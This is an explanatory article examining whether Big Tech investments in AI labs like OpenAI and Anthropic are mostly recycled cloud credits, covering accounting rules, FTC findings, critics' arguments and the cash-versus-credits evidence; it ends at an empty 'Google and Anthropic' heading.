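# Are Big Tech's Investments in AI Labs Mostly Recycled Cloud Credits?

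## The claim and how an investment can return as cloud revenue

Training a large AI model and running it for millions of users takes more computing than a young company can easily build. AI labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have rented it from cloud providers, companies that rent out computing in their data centres. The three largest are Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (AWS) and Google (Google Cloud). Microsoft has also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which rents from it, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. A lab can spend such an investment on computing from the provider that made it, which returns the money to the provider.

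Critics say that Big Tech's investments in AI labs are mostly recycled cloud credits. They usually argue that the provider pays for its stake largely in these credits, which are prepaid rights to use its computing. They say the lab then spends the credits, the provider reports cloud revenue, and stock market investors mistake that revenue for demand.

### How the claim spread

The claim took hold in November 2023. Jin and Dotan (2023), in *Tech Giants Spend Billions on AI Startups*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were putting billions into AI start-ups while charging the same start-ups to use their clouds. The rest of the headline read "and Get Just as Much Back". Two days later Wallstreetcn's *Everyone is learning from Microsoft and Nvidia!* (2023) repeated the argument, noting that Google had just agreed to put another $2 billion into Anthropic, which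 a few months earlier had agreed to pay Google Cloud more than $3 billion. Later that month Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, added credits to the claim, writing that a significant portion of Microsoft's money was coming as computing instead of cash.

The argument then widened to circular financing, in which suppliers of chips or computing fund, lend to or guarantee their customers. Fortune (2025) applied it to the chip maker Nvidia, which had invested in OpenAI and in CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips and supplies data centre capacity to OpenAI. By April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) used "circular" for any deal in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. That definition covers every supplier with a stake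 in a large buyer, whether or not anything is wrong with the deal.

The wording of the claim has also shifted. According to Om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI has spent all the money it got from Microsoft on Microsoft's computing. Market analysts at IDC (2026) write that a substantial portion of OpenAI's computing spend flows back into Azure revenue. Om.co's claim is only about the money Microsoft supplied, while IDC's covers OpenAI's computing spend regardless of who funded it. IDC's claim would be true even if OpenAI paid for Azure entirely from customer subscriptions.

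*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives the publicly reported sums invested in AI labs as of January 2025.

| Partnership | Reported investment | What the figure combines |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | $13 billion of funding commitments, plus a reported $750 million in October 2024 |
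| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | An initial $4 billion, plus $4 billion announced in November 2024 |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | $550 million, plus an agreement to invest up to $2 billion more |

These sums partly consist of money that has been promised but not yet paid. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes a Microsoft filing showing that the company had paid $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the end of September 2025. The sums have also grown a great deal since. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon announced $5 billion with an option for up to $20 billion more.

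### Three propositions in one

The claim bundles together three statements that need different evidence:

1. The investors paid for their stakes largely in cloud credits.
2. Most of the money returns to the investor.
3. The resulting cloud revenue is therefore poor evidence of real demand.

Each proposition can be true without the others. A lab might take most of an investment in credits and collapse before using them, leaving the provider with no cloud revenue. A provider might invest only cash and still get most of it back as cloud revenue because the lab has nowhere better to buy computing. Cloud revenue can also be a poor guide to demand if the lab has few paying users and pays its cloud bills with cash from other investors. The "therefore" in the last proposition is the weakest step, since it holds only if the investor's money makes up a large part of what the lab spends on the cloud.

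### Cash, credits and commitments

A cloud provider can invest in a lab with cash or credits. The lab can spend cash on salaries or on computing from a rival provider. Credits buy only the investor's own computing, and they cost the investor less than their face value because that value includes a profit margin.

In exchange, the investor gets shares, which are part-ownership of the lab, or a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares later. A convertible note is what the investor receives, so it doesn't show whether the investor paid in cash. In this argument, people sometimes mistakenly treat these notes as a kind of credit.

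A spending commitment is a contract in which the lab promises to buy a minimum amount of computing from a provider. The lab can pay with money from any source. Commitments can also be much larger than the investments that came with them. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) puts Anthropic's reported commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years and its commitment to AWS at $100 billion over a decade. Each is several times what Google or Amazon has agreed to invest, even including optional amounts.

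### A worked example

In a hypothetical deal, a provider invests $1 billion in cash in a lab, which must spend $700 million of it on the provider's cloud. Supplying that computing costs the provider $400 million. In a variant, the provider gives $300 million in cash and $700 million in credits. The last column shows the cash deal with another $2 billion of cloud spending, which the lab's customers pay for, at the same profit margin.

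| $ million | Cash | Cash and credits | Cash, plus paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays the lab | −1,000 | −300 | −1,000 |
| Lab pays for computing from the investment | +700 | 0 | +700 |
| Lab pays for computing from its customers' money | 0 | 0 | +2,000 |
| Provider's cost of supply | −400 | −400 | −1,543 |
| Provider's net position | −700 | −700 | +157 |

Whether the provider invests cash or credits, it spends a net $700 million and holds a stake priced at $1 billion. The lab gets $700 million of computing and $300 million to spend as it likes. The choice between cash and credits therefore matters less to the provider's finances than the prominence of the debate suggests, as long as the commitment is binding and the lab uses all the computing it has paid for.

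The choice between cash and credits matters more if the lab fails. Suppose it fails halfway through its computing and has no cash left. Under the cash deal, the provider has paid $1 billion, recovered $350 million and spent $200 million on supplying the computing, for a net outlay of $850 million. Under the credits deal, it has lost $500 million.

The lab's freedom to spend the investment also differs. Credits cannot be used at a rival's data centre. A lab that holds cash and has signed a commitment is tied to the provider for now, but it can pay the cloud bill from later income or negotiate looser terms, and spend the original cash elsewhere. Without a commitment, it could spend the full $1 billion with a competitor.

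The two deals also differ in how much revenue the provider books. Under the cash deal, the provider bills $700 million and, if the accounting rules allow, books that amount as revenue. Under the credits deal, revenue depends on how the provider and its auditors read the contract. If they conclude that the credits are in effect a discount, the provider books nothing for the computing the credits cover. If they conclude that the provider is in effect selling computing in exchange for shares, it may book up to $700 million.

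If customers' payments to the lab fund another $2 billion of cloud spending, the provider's revenue from the lab rises to $2.7 billion, and the required $700 million is 26% of that. Even if the lab had spent the entire $1 billion investment on its cloud bill, the share would be only 37%. The original deal still returns 70% of the investment to the provider, but most of the revenue now comes from people who chose to pay for the lab's product. If the extra $2 billion had come from other investors instead, the provider would report the same $2.7 billion, so distinguishing the two cases requires the lab's own accounts.

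### What the accounting rules allow

US companies book revenue under ASC 606, a standard written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Under this standard, a company can book revenue from a customer in which it has invested if certain conditions are met.

Under one accounting rule, a seller that pays a customer and then gets the cash back through that customer's purchases cannot simply count the purchases as revenue. Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*, a guide to the revenue standard, explains that cash and credits given to a customer reduce the seller's revenue unless the customer provides something distinct in return. In the standard's example, a retail chain commits to buying $15 million of goods, and the manufacturer pays it $1.5 million to alter its shelves. The manufacturer gets no rights over the shelves, so it must deduct 10% from the revenue on every sale,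 and it books $1.8 million on a first invoice of $2 million. If the seller does receive something distinct but pays more than it is worth, the excess reduces revenue. If the seller cannot reasonably estimate what it is worth, the whole payment reduces revenue.

Deloitte's examples involve goods and services, but the same reasoning applies to a stake in a lab. If the provider pays $1 billion for shares worth $1 billion, it has made a purchase and can count all $700 million of its cloud sales as revenue. If the shares are worth only $900 million, the other $100 million looks like a rebate to a customer. The share price therefore matters a great deal, and it is easier to defend when outside investors are paying the same.

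Accounting rules still apply when a cloud provider invests through credits, and the provider can still record revenue. According to the accounting reference site RevenueHub, a seller that accepts a fixed number of shares as payment measures the sale at the shares' fair value when the contract begins and ignores later changes in their price. Crowe's *Accounting for Share-Based Payment From Customers* explains that FASB issued a clarification in 2025 because companies had been interpreting the rules on such payments differently.

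A contract must also have commercial substance, which means the seller expects it to change the risk, timing or amount of its future cash flows. According to the accounting firm EY (2023), FASB included this test to stop companies from inflating revenue. EY's guide adds that a seller should be able to demonstrate a substantive business purpose. The seller must also think it probable that the customer will pay. If a contract fails either test, the seller must delay recording revenue. RSM's *Revenue Recognition in the Technology Industry* (2026) notes that this delay can be long even when the seller already holds nonrefundable cash. A cloud contract for computing that a lab really uses should pass the substance test fairly easily, but it is harder to judge whether a loss-making lab can pay over many years.

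An investor with "significant influence" over a company, typically through a stake of 20% to 50%, uses the equity method and reports its share of the company's profits and losses as its own. It must generally also disclose material dealings with the company as related-party transactions, as Tom's Hardware explained in an article on how little Microsoft had disclosed about OpenAI. Thurrott's *WSJ* summarised the same complaint by Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reports that in 2026 Microsoft stated its revenue from OpenAI for the first time, at $24.1 billion for the year to June. Such disclosure lets outsiders compare the revenue with the investment, though it does not change the revenue itself.

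None of this is the same as round-tripping, though online versions of the claim use the word freely. An anonymous web page, pq-cybarg's *Microsoft ↔ OpenAI*, describes a "credits round-trip" in which Microsoft "both funds and is paid by the same dollar". In accounting, round-tripping means sending money out and back through a deal with no real business purpose, to inflate revenue. The SEC (2005), the US securities regulator, charged Time Warner with doing this at AOL, its internet business. From mid-2000, the company gave other firms the means to buy online advertising that, in the regulator's words, "they would not otherwise have purchased". It typically documented each round trip as two or more separate, arm's-length deals. Much of the advertising was leftover space, but buyers seldom objected because they were in effect spending AOL's money. Time Warner paid a $300 million penalty and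 agreed to cut its reported advertising revenue by about $500 million, without admitting or denying the charges.

The main difference from AOL's advertisers is that a lab training large models needs computing whoever pays for it. This is a difference of degree, because without the provider's money the lab might have bought much less computing, or bought it from someone else. A provider could still act improperly, for instance by selling computing to a lab that has no use for it, or by hiding the link between the investment and the cloud contract. Brattle's *Risk Disclosure Lessons for AI Cos. From Dot Com Era* (2026) lists circular financing and related-party dealings among the areas where AI infrastructure companies may face heightened disclosure risk.

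## How critics, regulators and the companies describe the deals

The best-known critics object that the cloud providers are paying for part of their own growth, and that stock market investors value this growth as if it all came from independent customers. These critics do not accuse the providers of breaking accounting rules.

### The critics' case

Prompted by Anthropic's initial public offering, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* that Amazon and Google help Anthropic pay for the computing it buys from them. Anthropic can spend their investments on their clouds. In his account, their backing also made other investors more confident about funding Anthropic, which can spend that money on the same clouds. Baker concludes that "a substantial portion" of what Anthropic pays the two companies comes from them directly or indirectly, but does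 not estimate how much.

The direct route is fairly easy to check against Anthropic's cloud bills, and it involves more money than Baker counted. Baker puts new Amazon money in 2026 at $5 billion. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports, citing a company filing, that Amazon invested $10 billion in the second quarter alone. The indirect route is much harder to measure. A fund that follows Amazon into Anthropic is risking its own money, and if that counts as Amazon's money, the funding of almost any start-up with a famous backer looks circular.

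Baker also complains that Anthropic's shareholders report increases in its valuation as income, and attributes roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 to this. Amazon's share price was about 21 times its reported earnings but close to 40 times its earnings from operations. This may well mislead investors, but it has nothing to do with recycled cloud spending, because Amazon would have reported the same gain if Anthropic had bought all its computing elsewhere.

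Om Malik, who writes about technology at Om.co, describes two effects of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The cash Microsoft invests returns as Azure revenue, which helps it justify its spending on data centres. Microsoft also reported $5.9 billion of net gains on its OpenAI stake in the nine months to March 2026, mainly because OpenAI's restructuring had raised its valuation. Malik writes, "Nothing is improper, even though you know something isn't right."

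Malik also tried to work out who was buying Microsoft's AI products, which were bringing in $37 billion a year at the latest rate. Malik estimated that Microsoft's Copilot assistants accounted for $8 billion to $10 billion and Azure for the rest, with OpenAI as Azure's largest customer. Malik reasoned that if independent businesses had supplied 80% of the total, Microsoft would have told investors. The lack of such a statement is weak evidence, but Microsoft later disclosed $24.1 billion in annual revenue from OpenAI, which fits Malik's guess that OpenAI was the largest customer.

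The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, in *Why Did Microsoft Invest In OpenAI?*, is more concerned with Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. Zitron uses 2025 projections from the news site The Information to put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at just under 77%, and writes that Microsoft "funded and built the infrastructure of its biggest customer". Zitron also cites a report that several top Microsoft executives expected OpenAI's business to fail even as Microsoft was investing $10 billion in it. If that is right, they presumably wanted something besides a rising share price, such as OpenAI's technology or its business as a cloud customer. But relying on one customer is a different problem from paying for that customer's purchases, because Azure would be just as exposed to OpenAI if OpenAI had raised all its money from someone else.

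Press coverage surged in October 2025, mostly because of deals involving chips. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill data centres with Nvidia's products. Emily Forgash and Agnee Ghosh of Bloomberg reported on this deal alongside OpenAI's agreements with the chip maker AMD and the cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes their interview with Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025). Carvao saw similarities to dot-com companies that bought each other's services to look as if they were growing. He added that today's AI companies have real products and customers, but that their spending is outpacing their income.

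According to Quartz, analysts at Goldman Sachs listed the "increasing circularity of the AI ecosystem" among the reasons to fear a bubble, and Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley warned that circular deals can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value. A year later, the commentator Michel Santi (2026) reported in *The Rope With Which Tech Giants Will Hang Themselves* that the International Monetary Fund had warned about circular financing in AI. Much of this criticism concerns Nvidia, so it applies only partly to Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

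### The telecom boom comparison

Critics often compare the deals to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Malik's example is Lucent, which made equipment for telephone networks and lent start-up phone companies the money to buy it. Lucent recorded the loans as assets and the equipment sales as revenue, so its earnings looked excellent until the customers ran out of money. By 2001 it had written off billions of dollars of these loans, and its share price eventually fell from $84 to under $1.

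The AI deals resemble Lucent's in that a supplier is funding a customer that does not yet earn enough to cover its costs. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the investment and the sales. The labs have also promised to buy far more than they can currently afford. Malik cites a calculation by Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook that OpenAI owed more than $1.15 trillion under its infrastructure contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, when its revenue was about $25 billion a year. That is about 46 times its annual revenue, though the contracts run for many years.

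The comparison with Lucent is weaker on the form of financing. Lucent's customers had to repay loans, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Google mostly hold shares or convertible notes. A lab that misses its targets disappoints its shareholders but does not default. David Meier, an analyst at The Motley Fool, told Quartz that this makes the AI deals "a little bit different", since losses would spread through stock markets and pension funds instead of falling on a few lenders.

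The suppliers are also richer this time. *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, an October 2025 paper from the Swiss bank UBS, said the four largest technology companies would generate $203 billion that year after paying for their data centres and other investments. It also pointed out that Nvidia would invest in OpenAI in stages, as the project progressed, whereas telecom companies had made fixed and often speculative commitments. This is reassuring about the investments but less so about the cloud contracts, because a lab's spending commitment is a fixed promise that depends on a forecast of demand.

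Another difference is that Lucent's customers took the equipment away, while a cloud provider keeps its servers and can rent them to someone else if a lab collapses. This offers more protection if the lab loses out to a rival, which will probably want the servers, than if demand for AI falls everywhere and all the providers have spare computing at once.

Loans have become a bigger part of AI financing since 2023, which makes the comparison stronger. According to Epoch AI, a research group, institutional investors are lending money for Anthropic's new computing capacity, while Google and the chip designer Broadcom take on part of the risk. Baker writes that Nvidia has lent money to its customers and guaranteed their loans, as well as buying their shares.

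### What the FTC staff found

The FTC staff report of January 2025 is the most detailed official account of the cloud partnerships. In January 2024 the agency sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without opening a law enforcement case. The orders covered the agreements, documents explaining why the companies had made them, and analyses of the deals' effect on competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. To protect trade secrets, staff anonymised or blacked out much of what they quoted, so readers often cannot tell which provider wrote a document.

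Staff found that the partnerships required the labs to spend "a large portion" of the investment on the investor's cloud. They called this circular spending and suggested that the providers may have used it to limit their possible losses. They wrote that the provider was, to a significant extent, "effectively investing in the partnership through the provision of cloud computing". This is close to the critics' claim that the providers paid in credits, but it would describe a cash investment tied to a spending commitment equally well.

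Staff took the size of the commitments from press reports, not from the documents they had obtained. OpenAI had promised to spend "billions" with Microsoft. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it agreed to when Amazon invested a second $4 billion, and at least $3 billion with Google. Google had agreed to invest up to $2.55 billion, so even if Anthropic spent all of that with Google, it would need at least $450 million from other sources to meet its commitment.

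A minimum spending commitment may not have mattered much for OpenAI. Microsoft had been its exclusive cloud provider since 2019, so any money OpenAI spent on cloud computing at that time went to Azure, whoever had supplied the money.

The internal documents give some idea of what the providers wanted. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. Another document describes the commitment as having limited downside. If the lab could not raise or earn more money, the provider expected to recover what it had spent on infrastructure, and it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally. The provider was evidently counting on the lab to find money beyond the original investment.

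Staff also found that some of the labs' discounts were much larger than certain discounts the providers advertised publicly. They could not tell how the labs' discounts compared with those other large customers had negotiated privately. A discount reduces the revenue a provider earns from a lab, so it works against any attempt to make cloud sales look bigger.

The report leaves much of the recycled-credits claim untested. It gives no split between cash and credits and does not allege that anyone reported false revenue. Staff say that it is not a formal legal or economic analysis and that they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The evidence on commitments therefore supports the claim that much of the money returns to the providers, but it shows little about how they paid or how well their revenue reflects demand.

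Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the report but objected to its fifth section, in which staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He wrote that readers should "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, and noted that some of the analysis relied on public reporting. Neither disputed the finding on circular spending, which is in the fourth section, and both thought the company documents had added something useful.

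### Other regulators and later action

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships under its merger rules. According to the FTC staff, the CMA began investigating Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in August 2024 and Google's in October 2024, and had closed both cases by January 2025. It had invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a step before any formal investigation. A merger inquiry looks at influence over a company and at competition, so closing one does not settle whether an investor's cloud revenue reflects real demand.

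Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as part of its continuing investigation of Microsoft, sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors in early 2026. The main issue is whether Microsoft makes its software harder to use on rival clouds. An earlier demand, sent to Microsoft in late 2024, also included questions about AI, which reflected a concern that the company had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. That concern is about lost competition, not inflated revenue. The FTC had made no final decision by February 2026.

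The FTC confirmed a separate investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in September 2026. It concerns the dangers their technology may pose to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

### The companies' defence

At least one cloud provider has publicly denied that its investment in an AI lab and its cloud contract with that lab were part of the same deal. According to FTC staff, the provider said that one team decided to invest and a separate team negotiated the spending commitment. Staff responded that the internal documents suggest "multiple respondents may view investments as linked to cloud spending commitments".

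Both statements could be true, because two teams can negotiate separate contracts while their superiors insist that neither goes ahead without the other. The companies have since presented the two sides of a deal together. Slashdot's *Amazon To Invest Up To Another $25 Billion In Anthropic* describes Amazon's April 2026 investment and Anthropic's ten-year commitment to AWS as parts of a single deal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also open about the link in November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which also runs on Microsoft's cloud. "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other," Nadella said, as Quartz reports.

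Smith makes a better defence in the October 2025 essay, accepting that the deals are linked but arguing that there is nothing wrong with that. General Motors has a finance company that lends people money to buy GM cars. Few people object to this kind of lending, called vendor finance, because the buyers really want the cars. Smith thinks the AI deals are closer to vendor finance than to round-tripping.

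Smith's main example is Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI needs chips to provide its services, Nvidia's business is selling them, and payment for them goes only from OpenAI to Nvidia. Nvidia can raise money more cheaply than OpenAI, so it makes sense for Nvidia to help a customer that is short of capital. Investors can also see the arrangement, and Nvidia's share price did not visibly jump when the company announced the deal. But Smith says the deals increase Nvidia's losses if AI as a whole disappoints, although investing in several AI companies may protect it against the failure of any one of them.

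This reasoning applies reasonably well to the cloud providers, since a lab needs computing as much as it needs chips. The comparison with General Motors is less exact, because a car buyer repays the loan from wages, which come from outside the car company. A lab never has to repay a shareholder, and it may cover its next cloud bill by selling more shares to the same investor. The lab's revenue from its own customers is the equivalent of the car buyer's wages.

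Executives tend to answer the critics by pointing to the labs' customers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote on the company's website that AI was not a bubble, at least for Amazon. He noted that ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and that OpenAI and Anthropic were each reportedly approaching $30 billion in annual revenue. Sales on that scale are hard to reconcile with the idea that the labs exist mainly to pass money back to their investors. But they do not show that the labs can pay for all the computing they use, because a company's costs can be much larger than its sales.

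The UBS analysts argued instead that the circular part of the business was small. In their example, Nvidia would receive $35 billion for OpenAI's first large data centre project, about 13% of their forecast of its 2026 revenue. It might reinvest $10 billion in OpenAI, less than 4% of that revenue. The example covered only one customer, and by November 2026 Baker thought Nvidia was financing so many purchases of its own chips that demand would probably fall sharply if it stopped. The UBS figures are also weak evidence about Microsoft, whose AI revenue depends far more heavily on OpenAI.

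At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he saw nothing wrong in principle with circular deals between AI labs and chip suppliers. In Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he explains that a supplier can invest at the start and the lab can pay its share as revenue grows. But he admits that a lab can go too far if it signs so many deals that it needs $200 billion of revenue a year by 2027 or 2028.

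Baker and Smith disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Baker accepts that a large company may invest in a promising start-up that is also its customer, and Smith accepts that such deals can end badly. They differ mainly on how much of the spending would survive without the suppliers' support. IDC's analysts fall between them, calling the growth "real but not cleanly separable from investment activity". How far anyone can separate the two depends on what the labs and their investors disclose about how the labs pay their cloud bills.

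## Whether the investments were paid in credits or in cash

Securities filings and statements in court are the best sources on how the investors paid, because companies and witnesses can face penalties for false statements there, but these sources rarely mention credits. The most specific accounts come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and nearly all of those accounts concern Microsoft and OpenAI.

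### Microsoft's first investments in OpenAI

OpenAI was getting cheap computing from cloud companies before any of them owned part of it. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to those documents, AWS was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million in 2016, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. That August, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Musk about a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft, spread over three years. Microsoft got no shares for this, so it was not an investment, but both companies were used to dealing in computing instead of money by the time Microsoft bought its first stake.

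Microsoft agreed to that stake in July 2019, investing $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, in return for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Accounts conflict on whether it paid in cash or credits. Altman said at a conference that October that the investment was "cash" and not just $1 billion of Azure credits (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). Fortune (2019) had also called it a cash investment, while noting that some of the money might return to Microsoft. But Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes of The Information later saw internal data and reported that the deal included "a lot of Azure credits", which let OpenAI train its models practically for free.

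Both accounts could be true if Microsoft paid $1 billion in cash and gave OpenAI credits as well. If they conflict, neither is clearly more reliable. Altman spoke on the record but not under oath, and OpenAI had an interest in appearing to have $1 billion in the bank. The Information's reporters had data that outsiders cannot inspect.

The Information also reported that OpenAI had "barely generated revenue as a customer of Azure", because the credits covered so much of its use. Microsoft seems to have treated the computing more like a giveaway, at least in its internal figures. This is evidence against the idea that credits return as cloud revenue, and it comes from the deal with the most direct evidence that credits were used.

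Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money from Azure, according to GeekWire. She expected this revenue to far exceed the return on the investment itself, which OpenAI had capped at a very high level. That much revenue could not have come from the $1 billion Microsoft invested.

In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more but did not disclose the deal until January 2023. There is no public account of how much of this was cash.

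### The $10 billion of 2023

Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI was the $10 billion it agreed to in January 2023. That November, people familiar with the agreement told Albergotti that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the money. They said the funding came in instalments and a significant portion of it was cloud computing instead of cash. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

The small amount wired is weak evidence that Microsoft paid in credits. Ten months into a deal with instalments, it might have sent only a fraction of the money even if it was paying entirely in cash. The statement about cloud computing is much more direct evidence, but "a significant portion" could mean a third of the investment or nearly all of it.

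*Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025) cites a source who told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI paid for most of its training with credits Microsoft had awarded as part of its investment. The source said OpenAI paid largely in cash for inference, the computing needed to run finished models for users. Inference cost OpenAI roughly $8.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so if the source is right, OpenAI was paying Microsoft large sums of cash by then while still using credits.

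The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* repeats TechCrunch's finding without a source of its own, so it should not count as confirmation. *OpenAI's fast-growing revenues outpaced by massive scale of losses* offers a little more support. It cites unnamed sources who excluded Microsoft computing credits when calculating how much cash OpenAI used up in 2025. That only makes sense if OpenAI was still spending credits that year.

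### What Microsoft's filings and the Musk trial add

Microsoft's filings give the size of its investment in OpenAI but not whether it paid in credits or cash. The company first disclosed its $13 billion commitment in October 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's financial disclosures show how OpenAI is fueling growth*. A year later it began to report the amount it had funded separately from the amount it had promised, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) states that it had funded $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion. If that includes the full $3 billion from the 2019 and 2021 deals, Microsoft had funded about $8.9 billion of the remaining $10 billion.

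A company could use the word "funded" for either computing or cash, so the word doesn't settle how the investment was paid. The timing doesn't help much either. Microsoft funded only about $0.3 billion in the nine months to June 2026, which could reflect OpenAI slowly using up credits or Microsoft paying a few late cash instalments.

Microsoft's executives testified under oath in the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping. Satya Nadella said Microsoft had made three investments, each with a technology component and an investment component, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). Quartz (2026) gives the amounts as $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion.

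Piedmont Exedra lists the $13 billion separately from the supercomputers and cloud computing that Microsoft also provided. This is only weak evidence that the $13 billion was cash, because the wording comes from a reporter's summary of two and a half hours of testimony. GeekWire reported from the trial that, according to Nadella, computing was so scarce at the time that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so investing meant diverting capacity from its own AI teams. Under cross-examination, Nadella confirmed the figures in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion. The reports of the memo do not specify how Microsoft would pay.

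Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI was "upwards of $100 billion", according to GeekWire. This includes the $13 billion, but most of it went on infrastructure and hosting, as Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years* explains. The $100 billion should therefore not be counted as an investment in OpenAI or as credits.

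Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published how much of the $13 billion was cash and how much was credits, and coverage of the testimony and exhibits in Musk's lawsuit does not include a split. The lawyers had little reason to ask for one, because the case was about OpenAI's mission and Microsoft's influence over it, which did not depend on the form of payment.

The anonymous accounts come from different outlets over several years and broadly agree, so Microsoft probably supplied a substantial part of its investment as credits. It is unknown whether credits made up more than half.

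### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon's investments in Anthropic are easier to follow because both companies have described them in filings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) summarises Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026. Amazon invested $8 billion in convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought $10 billion of preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares, split equally between the Series G and Series H funding rounds. By the end of June 2026 it had invested $18 billion in total.

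Baker's lower figure for 2026 seems to include the shares that Amazon agreed to buy in April but not the Series H purchase. That purchase was part of a $65 billion round, most of which came from other investors.

There are no reports that Amazon paid for any of this in credits, but it has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more on terms that tie the money to computing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calls this a credit facility, which is an agreement to supply money on request and is unrelated to cloud credits. Anthropic would give Amazon convertible notes in return, or ordinary shares if the company has gone public by then. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares.

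*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors writes that Amazon, not Anthropic, has to meet the milestones, by delivering the computing. This is hard to check because Anthropic blacked out the capacity figures in the published contract, as *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) points out.

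Under either reading, Amazon's money becomes available as Anthropic's capacity at AWS grows, which is also when its AWS bills are likely to rise. Critics could fairly call this circular, but it is not payment in credits unless Amazon can supply the $15 billion as computing. Neither Zinner nor Cape Fear Advisors describes a right to do that.

Zinner writes that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of the older notes. They pay no interest and should have turned into shares, but converting them would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership limit. When the notes fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash. An unusual term lets Amazon choose a set-off instead, which cancels the debt against money that Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion, for example, it could keep that money and collect the other $4.2 billion in cash.

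A set-off would let Amazon recover its money from what it owes Anthropic, which presumably includes Anthropic's share of the sales when Amazon's cloud customers buy Claude. This could look like recycled credits, but it is a way for Amazon to be repaid and isn't evidence of whether it originally paid in credits or in cash. Amazon also has little reason to want repayment. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it valued the notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September 2026 because they can turn into shares now worth far more than the original loan.

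### Google and Anthropic

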